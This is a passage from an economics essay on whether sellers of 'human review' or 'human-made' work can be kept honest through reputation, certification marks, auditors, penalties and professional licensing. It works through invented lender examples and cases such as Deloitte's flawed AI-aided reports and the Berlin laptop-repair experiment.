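Paying for corrections instead of the label would help, but a reviewer who earns a bonus for every override will start overturning good decisions. A buyer could instead tie payment to results on planted tests that include both wrong and correct proposals. Somebody other than the seller would have to choose the test files, since a seller could make its own test easy. Most individual borrowers and patients cannot arrange such tests, so an outside auditor would have to do it.

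## How far reputation keeps sellers honest

Even without an outside auditor, a lender may keep reviewing loan decisions because customers pay a premium for human review only while they trust the label. A lender that skips reviews risks losing that income if anyone finds out.

### A price worth protecting

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the risk of losing customers is enough to keep a firm honest. In their model, managers care only about money, no court enforces promises, and customers can punish a cheat only by refusing to buy from it again. Customers also tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one of them loses them all. Even then, firms will cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of producing good quality, because they have no profit from honest sales to lose.

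Customers therefore have to keep paying more than it costs to produce good quality, so that an honest firm would lose income if it started cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the extra payment to "protection money". They conclude that customers should distrust a price that is too low, since a seller at that price would earn more by cheating.

This extra profit attracts new firms, which can't undercut the old ones without losing customers' trust. They compete instead by spending money on things that would be worthless if customers left, such as a logo or a carpet cut to fit one store. This spending works like collateral. A lender that has spent millions on advertising its human reviewers would have wasted that money if a newspaper discovered that it had no reviewers.

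Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, showed that sellers in a similar market stay honest only if the price exceeds cost by at least the interest rate times the money that cheating saves. If customers notice cheating only some of the time, the interest rate is divided by the chance that they notice.

### What the invented lender could lose

Suppose the invented lender earns a margin of *m* on each reviewed decision after paying the reviewer. If it skips review for a year, it saves $5 per decision. With probability *d*, somebody exposes it that year, and it then loses the margin on all future decisions. If a dollar next year is worth *δ* dollars today, that lost income is worth *δm*/(1 − *δ*). Honesty pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

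*d* × *δm*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5, or *m* ≥ 5(1 − *δ*)/(*δd*)

With *δ* = 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5%, the condition gives these figures:

| Chance of exposure per year | Margin needed for honesty | Total review premium | Within the $8 that keen customers will pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $26.32 | $31.32 | No |
| 5% | $5.26 | $10.26 | No |
| About 8.8% | $3.00 | $8.00 | Just |
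| 10% | $2.63 | $7.63 | Yes |
| 25% | $1.05 | $6.05 | Yes |
| 100% | $0.26 | $5.26 | Yes |

If the chance of exposure is 8.8% a year, a lender that always cheated could expect to get away with it for about 11 years, which doesn't seem a demanding standard. But the 8.8% figure assumes that customers pay $2 for human involvement itself, on top of $6 for preventing errors. If they pay only the $6, the margin is at most $1 and the chance of exposure has to be about 26% a year.

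Slow exposure also makes cheating more profitable. If exposure were certain but took five years instead of one, the lender would need a margin of $1.46 instead of 26 cents to make honesty worthwhile, because it would keep its savings from cheating for longer.

Sellers who cheat in Klein and Leffler's model can also gain by expanding. An honest lender must hire reviewers before it can take on more customers for reviewed loans, while a lender that has stopped reviewing can accept everyone who applies. If cheating doubled the lender's customers, a 10% chance of exposure would keep it honest only if its margin were at least $11.11.

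### Who finds out

Klein and Leffler had in mind experience goods, such as hamburgers, whose quality buyers can judge once they have tried them. Human review is a credence good, which means a borrower can't judge its quality even after receiving a decision, so exposing a dishonest seller depends on people who can see more than the borrower can.

Employees can see the most of what a seller does. Former staff helped to reveal how Cigna's doctors handled claims. According to International Accounting Bulletin (2026), the accounting and consulting firm KPMG agreed in June to stop bidding for federal work in Australia for three months after whistleblowers said it had mishandled clients' confidential information. A lender that dismisses its reviewers will have fewer employees who could report it, though the dismissed reviewers will know what changed.

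Experts sometimes catch what the buyer missed. In 2025 Deloitte, another of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms, delivered a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Letters the department released show that a welfare academic noticed references to books that didn't exist and told a journalist, who asked the department about them on August 22, seven weeks after the report's date. The supposed author of two of the books confirmed that she hadn't written them.

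Outsiders can check the footnotes in a consultant's public report but not whether a loan officer read a file, so the annual chance of exposure is probably much lower for the lender. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal records, as they have in the disputes over insurers' claims reviews, but people usually need grounds for suspicion before they sue.

The buyer may not want publicity either. The department told Deloitte that the errors were a risk to both their reputations. *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that, in a Canadian case, Deloitte helped a government write its response to a news investigation of Deloitte's C$1.6 million report.

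### Ratings and repair shops

Online ratings let customers pool what they know. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested whether this helps with computer repairs, another credence good. The researchers bought identical laptops in perfect condition and loosened the memory modules so that the computers wouldn't start. A repair shop could spot the fault at once and fix it by pushing the modules back in. The repair needed no new parts, so a large bill suggested cheating.

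In 2017 researchers sent undercover customers with a broken laptop to the 58 computer repair shops in Berlin that had at least three online reviews. Every shop fixed the laptop. Shops with above-median ratings charged an average of €43.48, and those with below-median ratings charged €59.52. Customers' ratings depended largely on whether the staff were friendly and the repair worked. Shops that gave visibly good service also seem to have done less of the cheating that customers couldn't detect.

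The review site Yelp uses software to recommend reviews it considers reliable, and it recommended only 23% of the Berlin shops' reviews. Shops with more positive recommended reviews charged less, but shops with more positive reviews that Yelp didn't recommend charged more, perhaps because some of those reviews were fake.

Customers who tried to diagnose the problem themselves did no better. In an earlier round in five other German cities, shops charged an average of €38 when the customer suggested no cause and €45 when the customer correctly suspected the memory, which was not a significant difference. When the customer wrongly blamed the main board, as someone might after looking up the error beeps online, the average rose to €67, even without one €450 bill.

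The Berlin result is encouraging, but it is only a correlation, and other evidence on reputation is mixed. Kerschbamer and colleagues report that in the student experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, people traded more when buyers could track how particular sellers had treated them, but only if there were no rules on liability or verifiability. They also cite a study of undercover visits to garages in which concern for reputation hardly changed how mechanics behaved.

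Borrowers would probably learn less from ratings than laptop owners did, who at least knew whether the computer started. Borrowers would rate a lender on its speed, its courtesy and whether it approved the loan. A lender that approved nearly everybody might have excellent ratings even if it reviewed none of its decisions.

### What Deloitte lost

The Australian department had hired Deloitte in December 2024 to check whether an automated welfare system was working as intended. According to Paoli (2025), Deloitte's report cited nonexistent research and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte said its staff had used generative AI to summarize the case and format references, which had probably contributed to the errors, but it stood by its findings. A department spokesman quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025) said the recommendations hadn't changed.

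Deloitte's client had expected expert work and careful checking, although Deloitte hadn't sold the report as "human reviewed". Deloitte acknowledged that its staff hadn't followed its internal policy on telling clients about its use of AI. Klein and Leffler treat a firm as a single decision-maker, but in a large firm, the employee who skips a check may lose very little when the firm's reputation suffers.

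The direct cost to Deloitte was small. It repaid the final installment of A$97,587, about 22% of a contract that CFO Dive values at roughly A$440,000. If the invented lender refunded the same share of its $8 premium, it would pay back $1.77 after saving $5, so it would still profit from cheating even if it were caught every time. A penalty of that size can deter cheating only if the firm also loses future business.

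It isn't clear that Deloitte lost federal work because of its report. The Department of Finance's *Use of consultants* (2026) lists A$47.1 million in federal consultancy contracts with Deloitte for the year to June 2025 and A$11.8 million for the following six months, half the earlier rate. But contracts with its rival EY, which had nothing to do with the report, fell almost as sharply, from A$39.0 million to A$10.3 million for the same periods. The department was also reviewing Deloitte's status as an approved supplier in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

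Similar problems have come up in other Deloitte reports. The Canadian report that Brake wrote about also allegedly cited research invented by AI (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). In October 2026, Western Australia sought a refund for a report on universities because it contained fake references and wrong sums, according to Stanciuc (2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). Unless Deloitte wrote that report before the 2025 scandal, the scandal wasn't enough to make it check its references.

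### When buyers stay away

Other firms have lost far more. PwC's federal contracts in Australia fell from A$352.7 million in the year to June 2022 to A$0.3 million three years later, after a scandal over the misuse of confidential tax information. Part of the drop came from the sale of its government consulting business, which became a firm called Scyne. PwC agreed not to compete for most government work until November 2028, according to the Department of Finance's *PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) Australia* (2026). It could bid for other federal work again from July 2025, but had won no competitive tender by early 2026.

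KPMG's three-month pause was much milder and didn't affect existing contracts. *KPMG Australia cuts 387 jobs as scandal collapses consulting revenue* (Cueto, 2026) reports that the firm had lost nearly a third of its consulting revenue over three years. The pause began only in June 2026, so it can't explain most of that decline.

A short penalty alone wouldn't keep the invented lender honest, even if exposure were certain. If customers came back after a year, the lender would lose one year's margin of $3 per decision, worth $2.85 today, which is less than the $5 it saved.

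A short exclusion can do more if the buyer also makes cheating easier to detect. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) describes how the government suspended a research company, McNair yellowSquares, for about a year. The company had introduced location tracking on its devices and spot checks by supervisors by the time it was readmitted.

A national government can tell all its departments to stop hiring a firm. Borrowers don't coordinate in this way, and many would never hear about a scandal. If exposure drove away only half of the invented lender's customers, the chance of exposure needed to keep it honest would double to about 17.5% a year.

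### Shared reputation

Customers who read that a lender faked its reviews may not remember which lender it was. Klein and Leffler point out that when customers can't tell firms apart, one firm's poor quality reduces sales across the industry, so that firm bears only part of the loss. If five similar lenders shared the loss equally, each would need a 44% annual chance of exposure to stay honest, instead of 8.8%. With 12 or more lenders, even certain exposure wouldn't keep them honest.

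Shared reputation also makes honesty less valuable to lenders that keep their word. If there is a 10% chance each year that a rival's scandal will destroy customers' trust in every "human reviewed" label, an honest lender has less future income to protect. The chance of exposure needed to keep it honest then rises to about 28%.

Australian consulting firms provide mixed evidence for this effect. By June 2026, scandals at several of them had led to calls for reform of the whole sector (Whitney, 2026, *Scandals at top firms spur calls for shakeup in Australia*). Federal contracts with the Big Four fell by 51% between the year to June 2022 and the year to June 2025. KPMG's fell by two-thirds and Deloitte's by just over a quarter, but EY's rose by 11%. If the firms' reputations were closely tied, EY should have lost business too. The government was also trying to use fewer consultants, so the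 overall drop isn't a good measure of lost trust.

### Firms with little to lose

Reputation has least influence on a firm that may not survive to benefit from it. If the invented lender had a 20% chance of closing each year, the chance of exposure would have to be about 53% to keep it honest. At a 50% chance of closing, even certain exposure wouldn't be enough. Klein and Leffler show that the problem is worse when everyone knows a firm's closing date. Customers expect the firm to cheat in its last year, so they won't pay extra that year. If the firm cheats the year before, it therefore has no extra income to lose, so customers won't pay extra then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

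A scandal at *Sports Illustrated* shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of lost trust from a firm's other troubles. In November 2023 the technology site Futurism reported that the magazine had published product reviews by writers who didn't exist. One writer's portrait was for sale on a website of AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, removed the articles and ended its contract with the outside company that supplied them, which had assured Arena that people wrote them. Two months later Arena lost its license to publish the magazine, but only after it missed a $3.75 million payment, so we can't attribute the loss to the fake writers. A publisher that can't pay its license fee also has less reason to protect its long-term reputation with readers.

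A new firm has no reputation to lose, so it can cut quality, take a quick profit and leave the market, which Shapiro calls a "fly-by-night" strategy. To prevent this, customers must refuse to pay a new seller more than they would pay for the lowest quality. An honest new lender would therefore have to review loans for free, losing $5 per decision, until customers trusted it. That could take many years, because customers can't see the reviews.

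## Certification marks for human work and human oversight

A new lender that can't afford to review loans at a loss for years might win customers' trust sooner with a certification mark. A certifier is a third party that lets sellers use a mark if they meet its standard. The certifier can visit a lender's office and test its reviewers, which no borrower can do. Customers then have to trust the certifier instead of the lender, and they may not notice if the certifier does a poor job.

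Checking also costs money. Suppose an audit costs $50,000 a year. The hypothetical lender earns $3 on each reviewed decision when customers pay $8, so it would need to sell about 16,700 a year to cover the audit. If customers paid only $6, it would need to sell 50,000. Writers' organizations, which run several of the marks for human-made books, avoid this expense by taking the author's word.

### Marks that rest on a signature

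Self-attestation is certification that rests on the seller's own signed declaration. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, introduced one such mark, Human Authored, in January 2025. Publishers Weekly reported that at first only members could use it, and only for books with a single author. By March 2026 the Authors Guild had opened it to anyone who publishes a book in the United States and planned to let publishers certify books in batches.

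To use the Authors Guild's Human Authored mark, an author registers the title and signs a license agreement declaring that people wrote the text. Non-members pay $10 per title and prove their identity through an outside company. Nobody checks the book itself. The Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* says there is no truly reliable test for AI-generated text that the Guild knows of. It compares the declaration to the promises authors make in publishing contracts, which publishers don't verify either. But a publisher that discovers a broken promise can sue under the contract and often has a lot of money at stake, while a reader has lost the price of one book.

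The identity check gives the Guild a real person to pursue, though it can't detect AI text. Authors also need special permission to register more than ten titles a year, which makes the mark less useful to somebody who generates hundreds of books. The Guild threatens cheats with claims for trademark infringement, breach of the license and possibly consumer fraud, but its FAQ lists no case where it has acted. The Guild expects enforcement costs to reach six figures. One $100,000 lawsuit would use up the fees from 10,000 non-member titles, so the Guild can't sue many people.

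The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* describes a public database where anyone can look up a book. The Guild's *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* recommend printing the registration number on the copyright page but don't require it. Someone could therefore copy the logo onto an unregistered book, and a reader would notice only by searching the database for the title. Guild members had certified thousands of books by early 2026. This is good evidence that authors like the mark but little evidence about readers, because members pay nothing for certification.

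Britain's Society of Authors offers its members a "Human Authored" label, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. A Canadian version followed in November 2026. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* limits the label to members' books published since 2020, because the union considers machine-written books before then extremely rare. Authors must legally declare that the text is their own intellectual creation. The union has almost 3,000 members, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). John Degen, who helped set up the scheme, writes in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026) that close to 100 authors had registered by the morning after the launch.

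Publishers have made similar promises. The German children's publisher Loewe puts its own "Ohne KI" ("without AI") label on books, as Galaxus' *Made by humans* describes. In October 2026, 18 German-language children's publishers introduced a joint mark pledging that people wrote the text, artists made the illustrations, and editors checked the result. The third pledge is a promise of human review, though of a person's work rather than an AI system's decision. No independent body seems to check any of the three (Hesse (2026), in *18 Kinderbuchverlage führen gemeinsames Anti-KI-Label ein*).

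### Marks that rest on the writing process

Books By People, a British start-up, sells memberships to publishers, who first answer questions about their AI policies. According to its page *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*, the company then briefly reviews each title, using accounts of how the author created it, the manuscript's history and what the company calls signature analysis. Books that pass get a mark, which readers can confirm through a QR code.

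The company also says the UK's Intellectual Property Office approved its rules. A trademark office examines whether a mark's rules make clear who may use it and how its owner will supervise that use, but it doesn't test whether the review catches cheats.

A manuscript history is harder to fake than a signature. A novelist who spent two years on a book probably has dated drafts, abandoned chapters and emails from an editor, while someone who generated it in an afternoon would have to invent them. But AI can write a clumsy first draft and a series of revisions, and this gets easier as models improve. Records held by someone else, such as an editor's emails, should remain useful as evidence for longer than files on the author's computer.

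Proudly Human (2026), based in Melbourne and Zurich, certifies "fully human-created" work in several industries. It announced its first certified publisher, Quibble, in April 2026 and has also certified a management podcast. It likens its standard to organic and fair-trade certification. Those marks took decades to become familiar to shoppers, and Proudly Human's mark is not yet nearly as well known.

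### Marks that rest on software

Another way to check a work is to run it through AI detectors. Press Gazette, a British journalism trade publication, built a tool called MadeByHumans with the software company Flip-Pay. The tool grades content as human-made, AI-assisted or AI-generated before publication, using detectors from other companies, including Pangram and identifAI. Pangram reports one false alarm in 10,000 for text. identifAI claims to detect 99.8% of AI-generated images and 91.8% of cloned or synthetic voices (AOP's *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool enabling editors to check for AI-generated content* (2026)).

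Pangram's figure measures how often the detector wrongly flags human writing, but a reader who sees a "human-made" badge needs to know how much AI writing gets through. Suppose that 20 in every 100 articles submitted to a newspaper contain AI text. If the detector misses one in ten of these, about 2.4% of the articles that pass will contain AI text. If writers learn to disguise AI text and the detector misses half of it, that share rises to about 11%.

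Buyers also have reason to doubt a detector company's own figures. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of advertising its AI detector as 98% accurate when testing on general-purpose text had found it to be 53% accurate. Both detectors and AI writing have improved since then.

In November 2026 Press Gazette said it was believed to be the first news outlet independently verified as human-made. "Independently" overstates it, since Press Gazette and Flip-Pay each own half of the venture behind the detection tool. Press Gazette's editors can also override a warning after investigating it. This is sensible when the detector makes a mistake, but it gives the outlet the final decision on its own badge. Other newsrooms are testing the tool (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified ‘human-made’ news outlet*).

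An AI-text detector can't help much to verify human review. If an editor carefully checks an AI-written article and changes two facts, the text will still look AI-written.

### What counts as human-made

By March 2026 the BBC had found at least eight initiatives offering labels such as "Proudly Human" or "No AI Was Used", according to PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On*. Creators have a reason to want a label even if customers won't pay extra, since people may mistake their work for AI output. The photographer Robert Wilson told PetaPixel that online skeptics had wrongly dismissed his photographs as AI-made. But the labels' standards differ. The Not By AI badge, one of the earliest, allowed up to a tenth of a work to come from AI (Willison (2023), in *Not By AI*).

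| Mark | AI use it allows |
|---|---|
| Authors Guild | Spelling and small grammar corrections, research, very general brainstorming |
| Writers' Union of Canada | Spelling and grammar checks, research, brainstorming, outlining |
| Joint mark of 18 children's publishers | Research, analysis, internal processes |
| Not By AI (2023) | Less than 10% of the content |
| MadeByHumans | A separate badge for work with disclosed AI help |

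If a novelist asks an AI model for a detailed plot and a cast of characters, then writes every sentence alone, the book could carry the Canadian mark, since the union allows outlining with AI. The Authors Guild considers this kind of help outside the spirit of its mark, although the Guild said in a press release that using AI for outlining doesn't disqualify a book. A 300-page essay collection with 25 AI-written pages would have met the Not By AI threshold but failed both writers' organizations' tests.

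Ordinary tools make these lines hard to draw. A word processor may correct a spelling, suggest a smoother sentence or rewrite a paragraph, all from the same menu. The researcher Sasha Luccioni told the BBC that AI use is a spectrum and needs a more detailed system than a choice between "AI" and "AI-free". A more detailed label would be more accurate, but readers might not care about the details. In Raj and colleagues' experiments, readers penalized AI help as heavily as AI authorship.

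Entangled Text reports that Austrian publishers judged a blanket AI-free sticker unworkable and chose a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use, while Belgian publishers were still considering a mark. Disclosure in a contract doesn't inform readers directly, but unlike a cover sticker, it allows the publisher to ask follow-up questions.

Labeling human work may eventually make more sense than labeling AI work. Sabine Bretschneider, an Austrian editor, argues in *Bitte die Realität kennzeichnen* (2026) that an "AI-generated" label is informative only while AI content is unusual. If nearly all advertising images come from AI, it would be simpler to mark the few that don't.

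### Whether any mark covers human review

The best-known certification for a company's use of AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It covers the company's management system, so an outside auditor checks that the company has an AI policy, gives people responsibility for it, assesses the risks and corrects problems. The company can exclude some of the standard's 38 controls if it explains why.

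The standard's guidance covers human oversight but lets the company decide where it is needed. A lender could assess the risks, conclude that AI may refuse loans without human review, document its reasons and still earn the certificate. Anthropic gained this certification in January 2025. Its staff read only a tiny share of flagged transcripts, but that wouldn't by itself break the standard, which sets no minimum.

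The phrase "ISO 42001 certified" can also refer to a person's training. Alex Januschewsky, an Austrian consultant who qualified as an AI officer under the standard, uses it this way in *KI-Strategie Österreich* (Januschewsky, 2026). A customer who sees the phrase on a firm's website might assume that an auditor has examined the firm.

Other schemes also stop short of certifying human review:

- The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them. For most such systems the maker assesses its own compliance before adding the CE mark. The mark is about the product, so it can't tell a borrower whether the lender's staff use the controls.
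- New York City requires an independent bias audit of some automated hiring tools. The auditor compares how often the tool favors applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups, which doesn't establish whether a recruiter looks at anyone's application.
- In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm tests controls that its client has described. In principle, a software company that handles loan decisions could include human review among these controls. The accountant would then probably look for a record of each review in a sample of files, and a careless reviewer leaves such a record too.

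American health insurance comes closest to having a mark for human review. The National Committee for Quality Assurance accredits health plans, and its standards require a doctor or another suitable professional to review denials made on medical grounds. Its surveyors read a sample of denial files, but they have accepted a signature, initials or the reviewer's electronic identifier as evidence that a professional reviewed the case. A doctor who denied claims in batches, as Cigna's did, could leave an identifier on every one. Translation also has a standard for human checking, which requires a second person to revise every text but doesn't measure how many mistakes the reviser finds.

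Firms make many claims of human review that no one has certified. The Media Copilot, which published Abu-Fadel's article about Press Gazette, tells readers that AI drafted the article and that editors then carefully edited it. This disclosure is more informative than most, but readers still have to trust that the editing was careful.

None of these schemes tests whether reviewers catch mistakes. Yet in some ways human review would be easier to certify than human authorship. A lender that sells 100,000 five-minute reviews a year needs about 8,300 hours of reviewers' time, or roughly five full-time employees. A certifier could check the payroll to see whether the lender employs enough reviewers. Having enough staff doesn't prove that they read carefully, so the certifier would also need to plant test files with known answers. Reviewing 100 wrong proposals and 100 correct ones would cost only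 $1,000 in reviewers' time, although preparing realistic files could cost much more.

### When the seller pays the certifier

Sellers usually pay for their own certification, so a strict certifier risks losing customers. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared websites that paid to display TRUSTe's privacy seal with other sites, using independent ratings based on problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% were rated untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

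A seal that is easy to get appeals most to sites that visitors have reason to distrust. A site that sends spam gains much more from it than a well-known bookshop does. Edelman found no such pattern for a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American organization that handles complaints about businesses. The site ratings in the study didn't measure exactly what TRUSTe certified. A site could have followed its privacy policy and still have been a bad place to download software, though visitors were unlikely to understand the difference.

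In 2014 the FTC said that TRUSTe had also failed, between 2006 and 2013, to carry out more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised paying clients. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, which is less than $200 per missed recheck.

A certifier can disappoint buyers even if it keeps its promises. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Alessandro Lizzeri, 1999) models a single profit-seeking certifier that can learn each seller's quality and commit in advance to a fee and a disclosure rule. In this model, the certifier reveals as little as it can while still persuading sellers to pay.

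Suppose, for example, that different lenders' reviews are worth anything from $0 to $8 to a customer, spread evenly across that range, and customers can't tell which lenders' reviews are worth more. The certifier gives its mark only to lenders whose reviews meet a minimum value. A lender will pay the certifier up to the extra amount that customers pay for a marked review. If the minimum is $4, marked reviews are worth $6 on average and unmarked ones $2, so the certifier can charge $4 per decision.

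| Minimum value to earn the mark | Average value with the mark | Average value without it | Fee per decision | Lenders that qualify | Certifier's income per lender in the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4 | $0 (assumed) | $4 | 100% | $4 |
| $2 | $5 | $1 | $4 | 75% | $3 |
| $4 | $6 | $2 | $4 | 50% | $2 |
| $6 | $7 | $3 | $4 | 25% | $1 |

A stricter standard reduces the number of lenders that can buy the mark. It doesn't let the certifier charge more, because it raises the average value of both marked and unmarked reviews. The certifier therefore earns most by approving everyone. Customers learn nothing from the mark, but a lender without one looks like the worst in the market, so every lender pays. If some reviews were harmful, the certifier in Lizzeri's model would exclude those and still not reveal which of the others were best.

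Lizzeri assumes quality is fixed, but a lender can stop reviewing at any time. If lenders could get the mark without reviewing anything, they would all save the $5, and customers who understood this would pay nothing for the mark. The certifier therefore has to require some real review to have anything to sell. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that such a certifier improves quality, but by less than if buyers could see quality for themselves.

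The Authors Guild represents the authors it certifies, so it may be reluctant to expose a member. But it isn't trying to maximize profit from its mark, and its honest members would suffer if readers stopped believing it.

Competition between certifiers could help. In Lizzeri's model, it can lead them to reveal everything they learn about sellers, because the best sellers will switch to a certifier that sets them apart. That only works if buyers know what each mark means. Few readers could explain how eight labels differ, and Amna Khan, a consumer researcher at Manchester Metropolitan University, told the BBC that competing definitions are confusing people. If customers treat all the labels alike, a seller might as well choose the cheapest and least demanding one.

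### How Gujarat made auditors more honest

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that found a way to make auditors stricter. The industrial plants in the study had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. For one common air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit. The researchers had other teams repeat the measurements, and these showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit.

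The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator on a two-year experiment that included 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the regulator:

- assigned auditors to plants at random
- paid them a fixed fee from a central fund
- had other engineers recheck some of their readings

In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

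The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. But the changes fit human review well. Lenders could pay into a common fund, a body they don't control could choose the auditor, and a second auditor could plant its own errors in some of the same lenders' files. Lenders would still pay for the audits, but none could reward an auditor for a good result.

The Gujarat audits also differed from a voluntary mark because the law required these plants to undergo them and the regulator could punish polluters. A lender that didn't like the new auditors could drop a voluntary mark or switch to an easier one. That would hurt the lender only if customers noticed and cared.

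### Punishing a false mark

Critics of human-made marks say that nobody can prove the claims behind them. In Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026), Cynthia Zhu, a co-founder of the music company HeartMuLa, argues that an artist's word becomes less reliable once the label starts to attract buyers, because lying then becomes profitable. The same reasoning applies to a lender that sells human review.

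Writers' organizations answer that the law can punish liars even if nobody checks the books beforehand. The Authors Guild denies that its scheme relies on honesty alone, because an author who signs falsely is liable. Degen calls the Canadian mark a promise to readers, not proof, and objects to people running other authors' work through unreliable detectors.

The answer is partly convincing, because a court can consider more than a book's style. It can order an author to produce drafts, emails and AI chat histories, and in a civil case it needs only to find that AI probably wrote the text. A lender's payroll and system logs would be even better evidence. But somebody has to suspect the seller first, and the penalty has to be large enough to deter cheating even though many cheats escape.

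If there is a 5% chance each year that someone exposes the invented lender, the risk of losing its $3 margin on future decisions costs it an average of $2.85 per decision. Cheating saves it $5 per decision, so a penalty would have to cover the remaining $2.15. Since the lender would pay the penalty only one time in 20, it would have to be at least $43 for every review sold falsely that year, far more than a refund of the $8 premium.

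Zhu suggests a punishment that doesn't require going to court. Musicians already accept a distributor's terms when they upload a song, so the distributor could ask exactly how they used AI and close the accounts of those who lie. This wouldn't make lies easier to detect. Zhu also wants an organization that sells nothing itself to define the terms, as the Open Source Initiative does for software. Lenders have no distributor, but a price-comparison site could impose similar terms on them.

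Regulators punish false claims about qualities that customers can't see. In 2024 the retailer Williams-Sonoma agreed to pay about $3.2 million for breaking an earlier FTC order on "Made in USA" claims. False claims of human review are harder to detect because a skipped review leaves very little evidence for outsiders to find, unlike imported goods, which have shipping records.

In the best-known American cases about human involvement, companies were accused of passing off human work as AI. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto, a restaurant-technology company, had said its drive-through AI eliminated the need for human order-taking, when people had to help with most orders. Three months later, federal prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with telling investors that AI completed its purchases, when workers overseas were doing so by hand.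 Companies made these false claims because investors were eager to pay for AI. If customers start paying a premium for human review, more companies will have a reason to claim that people reviewed decisions made by AI alone.

No regulator is known to have punished a company for selling human review it didn't provide. The closest case is the private lawsuit over UnitedHealth's written promise to its members, which the company denies breaking.

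EU law creates an implicit claim of human review. Because human-reviewed articles can be exempt from its labeling rule for AI-written text, a publisher that uses AI and leaves off the label implies that a person reviewed the text. If that isn't true, the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher for a large company. Fines that large could easily deter cheating, but a country needs an authority to investigate and impose them. Austria still hadn't named its market-surveillance authority under the Act in November 2026, according to Januschewsky, and a campaign group was publicly asking where people could report violations.

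## Professional licences, liability and insurance

Unlike a certification mark, a professional licence belongs to a person. A doctor, lawyer or auditor who approves work carelessly can lose the right to practise, and changing employers won't restore it. When a regulator catches a company in a false claim, it usually fines the company, and the employee who skipped the check may lose nothing.

Suppose a license lets a lawyer earn $40,000 a year more than they could without it, for another 20 years. At 5% interest, the license is worth about $500,000 today. If checking a court filing takes an hour worth $200, the lawyer should check whenever skipping the check brings more than a one in 2,500 chance of losing the license. If the worst likely result is a $5,000 fine, checking is worthwhile only if the chance of the fine is above one in 25.

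A license also gives employees a good reason to refuse when a manager wants them to sign off on cases faster than they can read them, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Patients have accused licensed doctors at Cigna of rubber-stamping denials.

### How a minimum standard can rescue a market

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* described a market that collapses because buyers can't see quality, so they pay only for the average and the best sellers leave. *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (Hayne Leland, 1979) showed that this is a general problem in markets with hidden quality, and that a legal minimum standard can sometimes solve it. Removing the worst sellers raises the average, so buyers pay more and better sellers stay.

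In this invented example, 100 professionals each offer a service, and the values of these services to a customer are spread evenly from $0 to $100. Customers can't tell the professionals apart, so they pay the average value. Each professional could earn 60% of their service's value in another job, and leaves if the price falls below that.

| Minimum value the license requires | Price | Professionals who stay | Total gain over their other jobs |
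|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| $10 | $30 | 40 | $480 |
| $20 | $60 | 80 | $1,920 |
| $80 | $90 | 20 | $720 |

Without a minimum, customers would at first pay $50, which is too little for anyone whose service is worth more than about $83. Those people leave, the average value of the service drops, and so more people leave until nobody remains. A $20 minimum excludes 20 people and keeps the other 80.

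An $80 minimum excludes 60 more people whose work was worth more than it cost. The best professionals would still favor it. For someone whose service is worth $90 and who could earn $54 elsewhere, the gain from staying in the profession rises from $6 to $36. Leland warned that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high.

Healthcare Economist, a blog that summarizes the model, says that a profession may also set the standard too low, and that voluntary certification would probably work better than licensing. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agrees that hidden quality commonly causes this problem but denies that it is enough to justify licensing.

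Leland's warning applies to human review. A profession that earns money from reviewing AI output has a reason to insist on review even where it no longer improves the result. That could slow the transfer of decisions to AI even if no customer chose to pay more for review, though customers would still bear the cost.

### What professions require of the person who signs

Professional rules generally treat AI output as the work of whoever signs it. In American federal courts, a lawyer's signature certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the filing's legal and factual claims. The American Bar Association advised in July 2024 that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the AI tool and the task. VinciWorks, a compliance-training company, reports that regulators in England and Wales have repeatedly warned lawyers that they remain personally responsible for verifying everything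 they submit to a court.

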